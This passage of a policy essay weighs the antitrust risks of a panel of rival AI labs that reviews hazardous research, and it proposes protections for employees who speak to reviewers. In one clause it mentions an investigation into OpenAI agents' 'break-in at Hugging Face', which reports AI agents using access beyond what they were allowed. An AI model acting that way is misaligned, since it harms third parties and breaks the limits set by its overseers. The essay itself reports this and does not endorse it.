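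A hazard panel could reduce competition in two ways. Labs that read one another's manuscripts may learn what their rivals plan to launch and compete less hard. They may also agree to withhold research that would have helped smaller companies catch up. The labs could answer that customers buy models, not papers, and that a lab can still use its method if the paper is withheld. But the second argument might hurt their case, because the established labs would be keeping the method from everyone else.

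Good intentions are not enough to make an agreement among competitors legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to prevent cheap, unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement restricted the development of a technology, which is closer than price fixing to what a panel of rivals might do.

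AI companies were already facing such a claim by late 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to any company slowing down by itself.

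The Trump administration has given the companies little encouragement. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called for deep suspicion of firms that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law, though he said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, and the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

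Existing antitrust exemptions don't fit a panel well. One US law makes courts apply the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Another protects companies that share information about cyber threats. It might cover a warning about Lab A's attack on water plants, but probably not a discussion of how to train models. Congress also let that law lapse for several weeks in 2025, so a panel can't count on it permanently.

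The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected competition experts' views on safety agreements among AI companies. Nearly all the experts opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The uncertainty already affects smaller projects. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another about attempts to copy their models.

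The EU also bans agreements that restrict competition, unless they bring benefits that outweigh the harm and meet other conditions. Companies have to judge this for themselves, and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they get it wrong. Constantin (2026) observed in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody to ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wanted in the United States. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this does not bind a court. Its competition chief was sceptical of the companies' case and argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

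A panel can reduce its legal risk by penalizing a lab for skipping a review but not for rejecting the verdict. Each lab would then decide alone whether to publish. The labs should also keep release dates and product plans out of their submissions wherever possible. Before the panel reads its first manuscript, the labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing, but it would help the labs defend themselves.

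Under this arrangement, a lab could submit a dangerous paper, be advised to withhold it, and publish anyway. If the panel complained publicly, it would probably tell attackers which paper to read. The contract should therefore give the panel the right to warn the government and the people who would have to defend themselves.

### What employees may tell the panel

A lab that submits its papers can still limit what a panel learns, because reviewers depend on its staff to answer questions. A dispute at OpenAI shows how risky those conversations can be for employees. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

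OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was.

Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

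Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. But employees at any lab could reasonably conclude that talking to an outside reviewer might lose them their jobs. The three researchers said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

SB 53 would not reliably protect someone who spoke to a hazard panel. It protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and a private panel is not on that list.

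The membership contract should name the employees who may answer reviewers' questions and let them discuss anything that bears on the hazard, including failed experiments and doubts about the paper. These employees would use the panel's secure channel, which would keep a record in case the lab later accused them of saying too much. The lab could still discipline anyone who sent its secrets elsewhere, but an independent arbitrator should decide any dispute over what an employee told the panel.

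Employees need a way to report a dangerous paper that their lab has not submitted. The panel's staff could accept only the title and a short description from the employee, then ask the lab for the manuscript under the contract. In a small research group, the lab might easily guess who complained, so the contract should forbid retaliation and make the lab pay the employee's legal costs if it retaliates.
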